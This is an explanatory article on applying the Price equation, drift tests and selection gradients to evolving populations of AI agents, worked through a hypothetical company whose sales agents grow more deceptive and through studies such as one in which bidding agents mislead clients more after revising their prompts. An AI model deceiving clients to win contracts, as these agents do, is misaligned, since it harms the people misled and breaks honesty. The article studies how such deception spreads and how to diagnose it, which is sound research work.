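# Detecting selection for traits in evolving populations of AI agents

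## What can change the traits of an evolving population

Some methods of building AI agents imitate evolution. A program tests a population of agents, copies some with changes, discards others and repeats the process, often for dozens of rounds. The population's average traits change along the way, including traits that no test rewarded. For example, agents may become more expensive to run or more likely to mislead. Evolutionary biologists have long studied why traits become common, and many of the methods for studying AI populations come from their field.

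Suppose a company runs 100 sales agents. They all use the same language model and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. Every week the agents bid for contracts, and the company replaces the 20 that won the fewest with copies of the 20 that won the most. Another language model rewords each copied prompt before the new agent starts work. Over ten weeks, the share of the agents' statements to clients that are deceptive rises from 10% to 30%.

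Quite different processes can produce a rise like this, so the two percentages are not enough to establish its cause. The natural explanation is that deceivers won more contracts and the company therefore copied them more often, and it may well be right.

The rate of deceptive statements is a *trait*, which here means any property of an agent that one can express as a number, such as accuracy or tokens used per task. The choice of number matters because different measures of the same behavior can move in opposite directions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid against each other for a client's business and measured their deception in several ways. Two models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2, revised their instructions with honesty as the stated goal. Afterwards, they put deceptive content into a smaller share of their turns, about 40%, but made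 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision with no stated goal.

An agent's *fitness* is its actual contribution to the next round's population, counted in descendants or in population share. A surviving agent counts as its own descendant, so in the company's scheme the 20 best agents have a fitness of 2, the middle 60 a fitness of 1 and the 20 worst a fitness of 0. *Heredity* is the resemblance between parents and descendants, and without it differences in fitness have no lasting effect. Here the prompt passes traits from parent to descendant. If an agent misled clients last week only because language models choose their words partly at random, its copies will mislead clients no more than other agents' copies will.

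The *mutation operator* is the procedure that turns a parent into an altered descendant, here the model that rewords the prompts. A *pedigree* is the record of which agent descended from which, and a *lineage* is one agent and all its descendants.

### Four causes of the same rise

*Selection* changes a population's average because agents with different trait values leave different numbers of descendants. If the 20 agents the company removes in a week mislead in 5% of their statements and the 20 it copies mislead in 15%, the average of all 100 rises by two percentage points, even with perfect copying. Ten weeks with the same 10-point gap between the two groups would produce the whole rise from 10% to 30%.

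Suppose instead that deception doesn't affect who wins, so the agents at the top and bottom of the ranking both mislead at the average rate. But the rewording model is instructed to make each pitch more convincing, and it tends to add false claims. Each copy misleads ten points more often than its parent, and twenty such copies again raise the average by two points a week. This is a *transmission effect*, a change that arises because descendants differ on average from their parents, whatever the cause. A chart of the weekly average would look the same in both cases.

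An operator can alter its material heavily without shifting the population's average trait. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) distinguishes biased mutation, which moves the average, from unbiased mutation, which scatters descendants around their parents and leaves the average unchanged. Frank writes total change as the sum of a selection part and a transmission part. The Price equation makes this split exact by expressing the selection part as a covariance between fitness and the trait.

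The experiment by Ying and colleagues shows a transmission effect in these terms, though they describe it differently. Each agent took part in a bidding session, reflected on it in writing and then rewrote its own instructions once. Where the instructions had not mentioned deception, the share of turns with deceptive content rose in all six models. For GPT-5 it rose from 64% to 78%, while the win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means a strategy that rivals cannot displace once it is common. But the procedure they describe never removes agents or copies some more than others. Each agent has one successor, so the whole rise comes from changes between parent and descendant.

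Frank points out that selection inside an individual appears, one level up, as a transmission effect. In certain yeasts, shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones and can spread within the cell, even though they harm it. An agent that reviews its session and keeps the tactics that won is arguably another case, with tactics in place of genomes, which is why it is still tempting to call this change "selection".

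*Drift* is change in a population's traits caused by chance differences in which agents leave descendants. Suppose three agents in a population of ten are deceptive, and each of ten new agents copies a parent picked at random. The expected number of deceptive agents is still three, but about 15% of the time there will be five or more. With a thousand agents, a jump from 30% to 50% practically never happens. Experimental populations are often nearer to ten than to a thousand, because every agent costs money to test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), on a system that evolves coding agents, reports runs of only 24 expansions, the steps that add a new agent. Noisy tests increase drift, because an agent can leave descendants thanks to a lucky score that it would not get on a second try.

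A trait can also change in every agent at once, with no births or deaths, when the underlying model or the tasks change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, and reports how two finished agents performed when their underlying model was swapped. The best evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of software repair tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% on o3-mini. The agent that started the run did better on o3-mini, solving 23.0% compared with 19.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because a new model affects agents differently, subtracting a constant will not remove its influence. It is safer to rerun the old agents under the new conditions. Otherwise the change will be counted as part of the transmission effect, since an agent on a new model differs from its former self much as a child differs from its parent.

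### Scores, fitness and what selection is for

In the company's scheme, the agents with the most wins get the most copies, so it is easy to treat the score as the fitness. Several real systems deliberately weaken the link between score and number of copies. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to pick an agent as a parent the higher its benchmark score, but less likely the more working children it already has, so it can pick a weaker agent with no children over a stronger one with many.

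The link between a prompt's average score and its chance of becoming a parent is looser still in *GEPA*, a method for improving prompts (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). In an example with three prompts and three tasks, prompt A scores 0.6 on every task, prompt B scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and prompt C scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. A has the best average, 0.60 against 0.57 for C and 0.37 for B. But GEPA draws parents only from prompts that hold the top score on at least one task, in proportion to the number of tasks they lead. It therefore picks C two times in three, B one time in three, and A never. If the run stopped there, GEPA would still return A to the user, because it makes its final choice by average score.

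A high score also doesn't guarantee good descendants. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four pools of four agents and had every agent produce three altered copies by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest mean improvement in any pool. They also measured how often existing selection rules would have picked the best parent. The rates were 17.5% and 8.8% on banking tasks, below the 25% expected from random choice, and 59.5% and 55.7% on coding tasks. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine responds to this mismatch by evaluating an agent on the pooled results of its descendants. To detect selection, fitness has to be measured by counting an agent's descendants in the pedigree. The benchmark score should be treated as another trait, which may or may not have affected that count.

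Even a correct count leaves it unclear which trait caused the result. *The Nature of Selection* (1984), by the philosopher Sober, illustrates this with a toy, a closed cylinder of stacked discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When the toy is shaken, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also share a colour, and the smallest are black. There is selection *of* black balls, because they reach the bottom, and selection *for* small size, because the small balls would still fall through the holes if the colours were assigned at random.

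Deceptive sales agents may win because clients believe their false claims, which is selection for deception. Or clients may care only about speed, and the prompts that lead to false claims may also lead to quick replies. Deception then becomes common by *hitchhiking*, meaning that it does not affect fitness but is correlated with something that does. In biology, one source of such correlations is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. *From Toys to Games*, a discussion of Sober's example, notes that traits linked in this way evolve together even if only one of them matters for survival. Similarly, an instruction such as "never hesitate" could easily lead an agent both to reply quickly and to make false claims.

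Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, denied that biologists are entitled to draw the distinction. Sober replies that if Fodor's argument were sound, every experiment to find out which traits are selected for would be futile, and he concludes that one of its premises is false. This reply is even stronger for AI agents, because an experimenter can edit one line of a prompt and run the agent again.

Hitchhiking is easy to confuse with selection for a trait. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long, and argue that the tails accompany success without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, males whose tails the researcher had lengthened with glued-on feathers mated more successfully, which is evidence of selection for the tail itself, at least in mating.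 Their formal definition of hitchhiking covers traits that a reward does not explicitly target, but such a trait can still be what earns the reward.

### What serves as the population

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Either part can vary and pass to descendants, and the records differ a good deal between kinds of population.

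| Population | What descends, with changes | Record of parentage | Record of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of self-modifying coding agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, on a fixed model | Tree of descent, with the code changes at each step | Benchmark scores and logs |
| Pool of prompts, as in GEPA | Prompts, on a fixed model | Parent of each admitted prompt, or both parents after a merge | Score on each validation task |
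| Family of fine-tuned models | Model weights | The base model, if the publisher declares it | Whatever evaluations the publisher or others have run |
| Outputs of one model during training | The probability of each answer | None needed, since each answer is its own descendant | Any score computed from prompt and answer, or from internal activations |

Archives and pools leave out offspring that fail the admission test. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits only offspring that compile and can still edit code, which was 51.3% of them in its run on software repair. GEPA admits a reworded prompt only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks. Comparing parents with admitted offspring therefore mixes the effect of the mutation operator with that of the admission test, and measuring the operator's effect alone requires the rejected offspring as well. Wang and colleagues break such systems into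 separate steps, which helps to locate the causes of trait change. Selection can act when the program chooses a parent and again when it admits or rejects offspring. The transmission effect arises between these steps, when a model analyses the parent's behaviour and rewrites the parent.

Nobody runs the whole population of fine-tuned models. Information about which model descends from which relies on declarations that may be missing or wrong, and researchers disagree about whether the spread of deployed models counts as evolution.

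Soubki and colleagues treat a model's outputs as a population whose members are pairs of a prompt and an answer. The frequency of a pair is the probability that the model assigns to it, and its fitness is that probability after a training step divided by the probability before. A pair that goes from 2% to 3% has a fitness of 1.5. Training does not change the text of an answer, so the transmission effect is zero for traits that depend on the text alone, such as flattery. It may not be zero for traits measured from the network's internal activations, because training can change how the network represents the same property.

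### What a remedy can reach

To stop the deception, the company's managers decide to penalise deceivers when choosing which agents to copy. If selection caused the rise in deception, the penalty acts on the cause. How large it must be depends on Sober's distinction. If deception only hitchhikes on quick replies, honest agents that reply quickly can take over without the company losing many contracts, but if the false claims themselves win business, the penalty has to outweigh the contracts they bring in. If the rise was drift, there was no selection pressure to correct, and repeated runs or a larger population would have shown this.

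If the rewording model is to blame, the new rule changes who gets copies while the copies go on coming out more deceptive than their parents. A classic result that Frank restates gives the size of the problem. Let every agent be either honest or deceptive, and let *q* be the deceptive share. Copying turns an honest agent into a deceptive one with probability *μ* and never the reverse, and deceptive agents leave a fraction *s* fewer descendants. Each round selection pushes the deceptive share down in proportion to *sq*(1 − *q*), while the operator pushes it up in proportion to *μ*(1 − *q*). The two cancel when

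*q* = *μ*/*s*.

With *μ* at 2% and *s* at 10%, a fifth of the population stays deceptive, although deceivers do worse in every round. Doubling the penalty *s* or halving the operator's bias *μ* halves that share. Even a complete ban on copying deceivers, which sets *s* to 1, leaves 2% of each new generation deceptive. If *μ* is larger than *s*, the whole population eventually becomes deceptive.

The operator's instructions are often easier to change. In the bidding experiment, Ying and colleagues found deceptive content in 82% of Gemini's turns after a revision with no stated goal and in about 40% after one aimed at honesty, though the number of deceptive claims per session went up. A penalty, by contrast, has to stay in force. If the managers drop theirs but keep the same rewording model, with *μ* at 2%, the honest share of the population halves about every 34 rounds.

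## The Price equation, with a worked example

The Price equation splits a change in a population's average trait exactly into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. George Price, a population geneticist, published it in 1970. The company with the deceptive sales agents could use it to find out whether its copying rule or its rewording model raised the deception rate, if it had kept the right records.

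### Deriving the equation

In a population of *N* agents, agent *i* has the trait value *zᵢ* and leaves *wᵢ* descendants, whose average trait is *zᵢ′*. Their average differs from the trait of agent *i* by Δ*zᵢ* = *zᵢ′* − *zᵢ*. E( ) is the average over the *N* parents, *w̄* is their average number of descendants, and *z̄* and *z̄′* are the average traits in the first and second generations. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in terms of the frequencies of types. The derivation is a little shorter with individual agents.

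Each parent contributes *wᵢ* descendants with an average trait of *zᵢ′*, so the average of the second generation is

*z̄′* = E(*wz′*) / *w̄*.

Multiply both sides by *w̄*, and write each *z′* as *z* + Δ*z*:

*w̄z̄′* = E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Now subtract *w̄z̄* from both sides. The left side becomes *w̄* times the change in the average trait:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = [E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*] + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The bracket holds the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. Hence

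*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when agents with high trait values leave more descendants than average. The second term is the part due to transmission. It weights each parent's Δ*z* by its number of descendants, so childless parents don't contribute. Dividing both terms by *w̄* puts them in the units of the trait, and Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* is called the *selection differential*.

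The company keeps the population at 100 agents, so mean fitness *w̄* is 1. If selection alone caused the weekly rise of 0.02 in the trait's mean, the first term is 0.02 and the second is zero. If the rewording model alone caused it, the values are swapped.

### The records it needs

The calculation requires the trait values in both generations and the parent of every descendant. Fitness doesn't have to be measured separately, because each agent's descendants can be counted from the list of parents. The average trait values alone give only the sum of the two terms.

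Descendants count towards their parent's group, whatever their own traits. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) gives the example of a 160 cm parent whose child grows to 170 cm, where the child counts towards the reproductive success of the 160 cm group. Similarly, a deceptive agent with an honest parent counts towards the reproductive success of honest agents, and its deception goes into the transmission term. Comparing the share of deceptive agents before and after would mix the effects of selection and transmission.

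Some AI populations include agents with two parents or none. GEPA, the prompt-improvement method, sometimes merges two prompts, and Frank notes that each parent can then be credited with a fraction of the descendant. Developers may also add a hand-written agent that has no parent in the population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation with a third term for such cases. In a simplified version that Frank gives, if a fraction *p* of the new generation has no parents, the total change is (1 − *p*) times the usual two terms, divided by *w̄*, plus *p* times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average. If a fifth of the new agents are newcomers that score 0.6 above the old average, they add 0.12 to the change in the average without any selection or transmission.

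The calculation is best done round by round. Suppose the rewording model makes some agents more deceptive in week one, and those agents then win more contracts and are copied more in week two. A single calculation that treats the agents of week zero as the parents of those in week two assigns the entire rise in deception to the transmission term, including the part that came from winning contracts.

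Some traits are categories rather than numbers, such as which of three negotiating tactics an agent uses. One can score each tactic as a separate 0-or-1 trait and apply the equation three times. Mann derives a version that describes the changes in all the categories' shares together. In his example, a shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, and a child picks only red ones. Selection changes the shares by +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. If half the red balls then turn green, transmission changes them by −1/2, +1/2 and 0. In total, red gains 1/6 instead of the 2/3 it would have gained from selection alone, green gains 1/6, and blue loses 1/3.

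### Four agents

Four agents have trait values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The first leaves no descendants, the second and third leave one each, and the fourth leaves two.

| Agent | Trait *z* | Descendants *w* | Average trait of descendants *z′* | Δ*z* | *wz* | *w*Δ*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | none | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
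| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.3000 | 1 | | | 0.4000 | −0.0875 |

Since *w̄* is 1, the selection term is 0.4000 − 0.3000 = +0.1000. The transmission term is the average of the last column, −0.0875. They add up to +0.0125, and the four descendants do average 0.3125. (Many statistics programs divide a covariance by *N* − 1 instead of *N*. Here that would give +0.1333, and the sum would no longer match.)

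Differences in reproduction alone would have raised the average by a third, but the descendants scored lower than their parents, which cancelled nearly all of that gain. The average therefore rose only from 0.3000 to 0.3125, and someone who saw only those two numbers would miss both effects.

The two terms can cancel exactly, and Frank treats the balance between mutation and selection as one such case. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the population stays deceptive, selection contributes −0.016 and transmission +0.016 in every round. The managers would see no change in the share of deceptive agents and might well conclude that their penalty does nothing.

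Reading the terms this way can mislead when scores are noisy, as they are for language-model agents. Suppose all four agents have the same trait value, 0.3, their scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 by luck, and the agents with lucky scores got more copies. The copies are perfect, and on new tests they all score 0.3. The selection term is still +0.1000, and the transmission term is now −0.1000. A reader could conclude that a harmful mutation operator had undone strong selection, but there were no differences in the trait to inherit, and the operator did no harm.

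Plant and animal breeders have long known this problem. In Frank's derivation, a parent's trait has a heritable part and a non-heritable part. The transmission term cancels the non-heritable part's contribution to the selection term, so only the covariance between fitness and the heritable part remains. For AI agents, the remedy is to retest the parents after the program has chosen which to copy, and to use only the new scores as *z*. In the example, both terms would then be close to zero.

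### Another way to split the same change

The division into two terms is not unique. Frank also derives the form

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z′*)/*w̄* + E(Δ*z*).

Here the covariance is between fitness and the average trait of the descendants, and the second term is the unweighted average of Δ*z* over all parents. This includes parents without descendants, so we need to know what trait value their descendants would have had. If the first agent's descendants would have scored 0.10, the four values of *z′* are 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. The selection term becomes +0.0750 and the transmission term −0.0625, and the sum is again +0.0125.

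The forms differ in which term includes −0.0250, the covariance between fitness and Δ*z*. In this example, the differences between parents shrink by a quarter when passed to descendants. The standard form includes the full differences in the selection term and the shrinkage in the transmission term. The alternative form includes only the inherited differences in the selection term, which is therefore three quarters of 0.1000, or 0.0750.

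Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, strongly favours the alternative form because its first term contains every effect of fitness and its second measures only transmission. This is useful for judging a mutation operator, since E(Δ*z*) is the average change the operator would cause if every agent were a parent, regardless of which agents the program copied.

Frank considers both forms useful but gives a case that favours the standard one. In it, very sick individuals never reproduce, but would have very abnormal offspring if they did, while everyone else's offspring resemble their parents. E(Δ*z*) then differs from zero even though there is no biased transmission in the population. The same problem could arise with an agent whose prompt is too garbled to win anything, if the rewording model would replace it with something entirely different.

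The alternative form can also be very sensitive to the missing values. If the first agent's descendants would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.10, the selection term becomes −0.0250 and the transmission term becomes +0.0375, so both change sign because of an agent that left no descendants. A biologist can usually only guess at such a value. With AI agents, researchers can run the mutation operator on the childless agents, test the results and then discard them. Where that is too expensive, the standard form is safer because it uses only observed values.

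### Selection or luck

Both forms describe what happened, including what happened by chance. Even if a program picked parents by lottery, the covariance would almost never be exactly zero. The selection term therefore includes drift, and the equation alone is not enough to distinguish selection from drift.

A simple method is to shuffle the descendant counts among the agents, recalculate the covariance and see how often it is at least as large as the one observed. The counts 0, 1, 1 and 2 can fall on four agents in 12 different ways. The covariances range from −0.1000 to +0.1000, and only the observed arrangement reaches +0.1000. If the counts had nothing to do with the trait, a result this extreme would occur with probability *p* = 1/12, or about 8%. Allowing for selection in either direction doubles this to 1/6. Since 1/12 is the smallest value these counts can give and is still above the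 usual 5% threshold, four agents cannot establish selection here, however strong it was.

The power of the test grows quickly with the population. If half the agents leave two descendants and the other half none, the smallest possible *p* is 1/20 with six agents and 1/70 with eight. The company's 100 agents have too many arrangements to list, but a few thousand random shuffles are enough to estimate *p*. When the population is small, researchers can also combine rounds. If the most extreme of 12 arrangements occurred in two consecutive rounds, the joint probability would be 1/144, as long as luck in one round does not carry over to the next. Even then, a small *p* does not show whether the trait itself causes the extra descendants, which selection gradients are used to investigate.

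Shuffling is valid only if, without selection, every agent would have had the same chance of receiving each count. Several common arrangements violate this:

- **Agents of different ages.** In an archive that keeps all its members, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, early agents have had more rounds in which to become parents. If deception rises during the run because of the mutation operator, the old, honest agents may have more descendants simply because they are old, and shuffling across the whole archive could suggest selection for honesty. The remedy is to count descendants round by round and to shuffle only among agents that were available as parents in that round.
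- **Close relatives.** Suppose 50 agents carry copies of one prompt, 50 carry copies of another, and the first group takes over. Shuffling individual agents would give a tiny *p*, as if there were 100 independent observations. But there are only two prompts, and they may differ in dozens of ways. Shuffling whole families is more honest, and with two families it can't show anything.
- **Separate pools.** When agents compete only within their own run or on their own tasks, counts must stay within that group. Otherwise a difference between easy and hard tasks can pass for selection.

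Sometimes shuffling is unnecessary because the program's selection rule is known. Suppose the program draws four parents from the four agents, one at a time, and each agent's chance of being drawn is always proportional to its trait value. The expected numbers of descendants are then 0.33, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67, and their covariance with the trait is +0.0833. This covariance is the selection built into the rule, and the remaining +0.0167 of the observed +0.1000 is drift. Biologists have to estimate expected fitness from scattered observations, whereas many AI systems calculate it before every draw. If the rule uses noisy test scores, however, the +0.0833 still includes the luck in those scores.

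Stochastic versions of the equation are based on this replacement of actual by expected numbers. As Frank describes them, the standard equation deals with the one set of descendants that appeared, and a stochastic version deals with all the sets that might have appeared and their probabilities. Stochastic versions can reveal effects that are easy to overlook. Suppose one agent always leaves one descendant and a second leaves either none or two, with equal probability. Both leave one on average, but the first agent's share of the next generation is either all of it or a third, which averages two thirds. The variation puts the second agent at a disadvantage because when it leaves two descendants, it also increases the total by which its count is divided. The effect is large in tiny populations and disappears when the program keeps the total number of descendants fixed.

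### Uses in digital evolution

*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by mutating and recombining candidates. Many researchers explained the success of these algorithms by John Holland's schema theorem, under which fragments found in above-average candidates become more common. Altenberg argued that the theorem doesn't show how well a genetic algorithm performs. The algorithm performs well only if fitter parents tend to have fitter offspring under the mutation and recombination operators in use, and the Price equation makes that assumption explicit. The assumption failed in the agent pools of Wang and colleagues, where the best scorer was never the best parent.

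MacCallum and colleagues (2012) used the Price equation to find out why an evolving population had stopped improving. Their experiment, DarwinTunes, started from short loops of sound that reproduced with random mutations, and listeners' ratings determined which loops had offspring. According to *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, the harmonies and rhythms moved towards those of Western pop music. To explain why progress later slowed, MacCallum and colleagues separated the effect of listeners' choices from the effects of reproduction, and attributed most of the slowdown to less faithful transmission. As the loops became more musical, good ones apparently became harder to pass on intact, and adding more listeners would not have solved that problem.

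Cultural evolution also gives a reason not to assume that a steady trend comes from selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes a hypothetical case in which songs become simpler and easier to sing over many decades, too consistently for chance to explain. If a feature of an animal's body changed this way, selection would be the only plausible explanation. But singers may simplify songs as they learn them, so the trend can arise even if no song is more popular than another. According to the article, MacCallum and colleagues are among those who assumed selection, although they did at least examine transmission. A language model that rewrites prompts is much more like the singer than like a random mutation, because it has its own instructions and tendencies.

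The most thorough measurement of both terms comes from Avida, a software environment in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time and earn more of it by performing logical operations. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, recorded every program's traits and parent for 14,000 generations. They kept the population at 400, small by Avida's standards, to make tracking every lineage manageable, and measured three traits:

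- The information in a program's code that helps it reproduce had a clearly positive selection term and a clearly negative transmission term. Carriers of more information reproduced more, and mutations mostly destroyed it.
- Program length, which they studied in a separate run with 1,400 programs, had a weakly negative selection term and a weakly positive transmission term. The researchers had made insertions ten times as frequent as deletions, which could explain why mutation tended to lengthen the programs.
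- As a neutral marker, they used the difference in frequency between two instructions that do nothing in most positions. Both terms stayed close to zero throughout.

Mirmomeni and colleagues treat the gap between the two terms as the sign of selection. That works when selection and mutation oppose each other, but a biased operator can create a gap without any selection. It is therefore better to examine the covariance separately. A near-zero average can also result from selection that changed direction. Program length at times fell and later rose, and averaging over the whole run weakened the signal.

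They also checked whether the two sides of the equation agreed, as they must, exactly, in a population of any size if the counts are complete. The points lay close to the line of equality but slightly below it, which they attribute to the small population and take as evidence that the equation is more than a tautology. The mismatch more likely comes from the bookkeeping, for example from programs that live through more than one generation. The equation is therefore useful for checking records, because if the terms do not add up to the observed change, a parent is missing or there is a counting error.

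### Can an identity explain anything?

The equation is true of any set of numbers, so some critics consider it empty. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who compare it to a mirage that makes biologists believe they have a model. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you must always score one goal more than your opponent, which is always right but doesn't help anyone win.

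Frank, who called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, agrees that it cannot solve any problem that other methods can't. He replies that much of mathematics and statistics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful way. Analysis of variance, for instance, also just divides a total into parts. *Price's equation made clear* accepts that the equation predicts nothing but says that critics who call it useless misunderstand how biologists use it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, uses the same partition, with an added noise term, to write natural selection and common methods of training neural networks as one formula. He concedes that this formula is also only notation and says its value lies in the connections it reveals.

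The Price equation can help find the cause of a past change, even though it is an identity. The identity guarantees only that the two terms add up to +0.0125. Their individual values, +0.1000 and −0.0875, come from the records and could have been different.

*The problem with the price equation* (2020) raises a more serious objection, that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless unless a simple linear model really describes the population. Suppose agents win the most contracts when 30% of their statements are deceptive, and fewer the further they are from 30% in either direction. The covariance between deception and fitness is then positive in a population that averages 10% and negative in one that averages 50%. It is zero in a population spread evenly around 30%, even though deception matters a great deal to every agent's success. Each covariance correctly accounts for its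 own round, but none of them is "the strength of selection on deception".

*The Generalized Price Equation* concludes that there are many Price-like equations, one for each model that might have produced the data. All of them are identities, but each is meaningful only if its model is the right one. We can choose the model with ordinary statistical methods, which in the example would mean fitting a curve for fitness instead of a straight line. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* makes a similar argument about Hamilton's rule for the evolution of altruism. More than one version of the rule is always correct, so a good one should also separate the constants of the model from the current state of the population.

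Both sides seem right, but about different questions. The equation shows how much of last week's rise came through unequal copying, without any model of why deceivers win. Predicting what will happen if we double the penalty requires assumptions about how fitness depends on deception. The equation can still detect the selection in the curved example. Mann points out that if the trait is defined as an agent's squared distance from the average, the equation shows whether selection is removing the extremes while leaving the average alone.

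The equation alone also does not predict the following round, because the new generation has its own fitnesses and descendants. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains when one can continue the calculation. If there are only two types of agent, the average determines the whole population, so one only needs to know how fit each type is. With more types, or a trait that varies continuously, one must also make an assumption, such as a bell-shaped distribution. Frank replies that every method needs such assumptions to make predictions, so this is not a defect specific to the Price equation.

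*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, July 2026) tested a scaling law for populations of language-model agents. Qian had derived the law from the Price equation by balancing selection against control, and he published his predictions and success criteria before running the experiment. Twenty agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly chose among 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. One reward grew towards position 12, where it was worth 12*g*. The designers' target was position 0, where agents earned a control bonus *γ*. Agents also earned a small reward for being near one another. The law predicted that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to *Vg*/*γ*, where *V* is the variance of the agents' positions.

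Qian ran nine combinations of *g* and *γ* eight times each. The law applies only while the agents stay spread out, for which he had set a minimum variance of 5.31. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs, with a highest variance of 4.85 and a median of zero. In the three combinations where the bonus exceeded 12*g*, all 20 agents sat exactly on the target in every measured round. In the other six, they mostly gathered at or near the reward's peak, though with *g* at 0.7 and *γ* at 6, seven runs ended near the peak and one almost on the target. Under the rules fixed beforehand, the test was inconclusive, and Qian describes the law as neither confirmed nor falsified. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had also failed to produce the conditions the law requires.

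The failure concerns the added assumption that a population keeps its variance and responds smoothly to incentives, not the Price equation itself, which no experiment could refute. A success would not have shown selection among agents either, because Qian's agents choose positions and do not reproduce. Every agent has a fitness of 1, as in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, so the covariance is zero and all change is in the transmission term.

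A betting market in the same paper is closer to selection, if an agent's share of the total wealth counts as its population share. Three agents bet on the same hidden bit. One saw it clearly, and the others saw it through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the clear view ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. Since nobody's sensor changed, the covariance term accounts for the whole rise in the wealth-weighted accuracy of the sensors. In another version, two of the agents received identical information and should have ended up equally rich, but they did not in two of the four runs that Qian could score. This difference was drift, because the agents tended to stake everything on one outcome and a single unlucky bet could ruin an agent for good.

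## Whether the trait itself is favoured or only a correlated one

Suppose the company with the deceptive sales agents has retested them, applied the Price equation and shuffled the descendant counts, and has found that deceptive agents leave more descendants than chance would explain. The company still doesn't know whether deception itself wins contracts, or whether quick replies win them and deceptive agents tend to reply quickly.

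The selection differential is positive whether selection favours the trait itself or only a positively correlated one, because it includes everything that links the trait to success. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) recounts how biologists dealt with this problem. They used to estimate selection one trait at a time, and in 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised the habit of dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) then showed how to measure selection on several traits at once.

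### Selection gradients

Their method is a multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits. An agent's relative fitness is its number of descendants divided by the population's average. Each trait is standardised, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. With token use as *z*₁ and accuracy as *z*₂, the regression fits

relative fitness = 1 + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + error.

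The coefficients *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the *selection gradients*. If two agents are equally accurate but one uses a standard deviation more tokens, their relative fitness differs on average by *β*₁.

To see how gradients relate to differentials, take the covariance of both sides with each trait in turn. The fitted error does not correlate with either trait, standardised traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is their correlation *r*. The two selection differentials are therefore

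*S*₁ = *β*₁ + *rβ*₂

*S*₂ = *rβ*₁ + *β*₂.

Each differential is the sum of direct selection on the trait and indirect selection through the other trait. With any number of traits, the equations become **S** = **Pβ**, where **S** is the list of differentials, **β** the list of gradients and **P** the covariance matrix of the traits. Solving for the gradients gives

**β** = **P**⁻¹**S**,

where **P**⁻¹ is the inverse of **P**.

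Suppose token use and accuracy correlate at 0.8 and have differentials of −0.5 and −0.4. Someone who looked only at the differentials would conclude that selection acts against both. The gradients are

*β*₁ = (−0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.18 / 0.36 = −0.5

*β*₂ = (−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0.

Among agents that use the same number of tokens, the accurate ones are no more likely to be removed than the others. Average accuracy falls only because selection removes agents that use many tokens, and those agents tend to be accurate. If the standard deviation of accuracy is ten percentage points, selection lowers the average by four points in one round.

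A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured both traits in 1,751 agents that solved arithmetic problems and found a correlation of 0.82. Accuracy also fell in that experiment when only tokens had a price.

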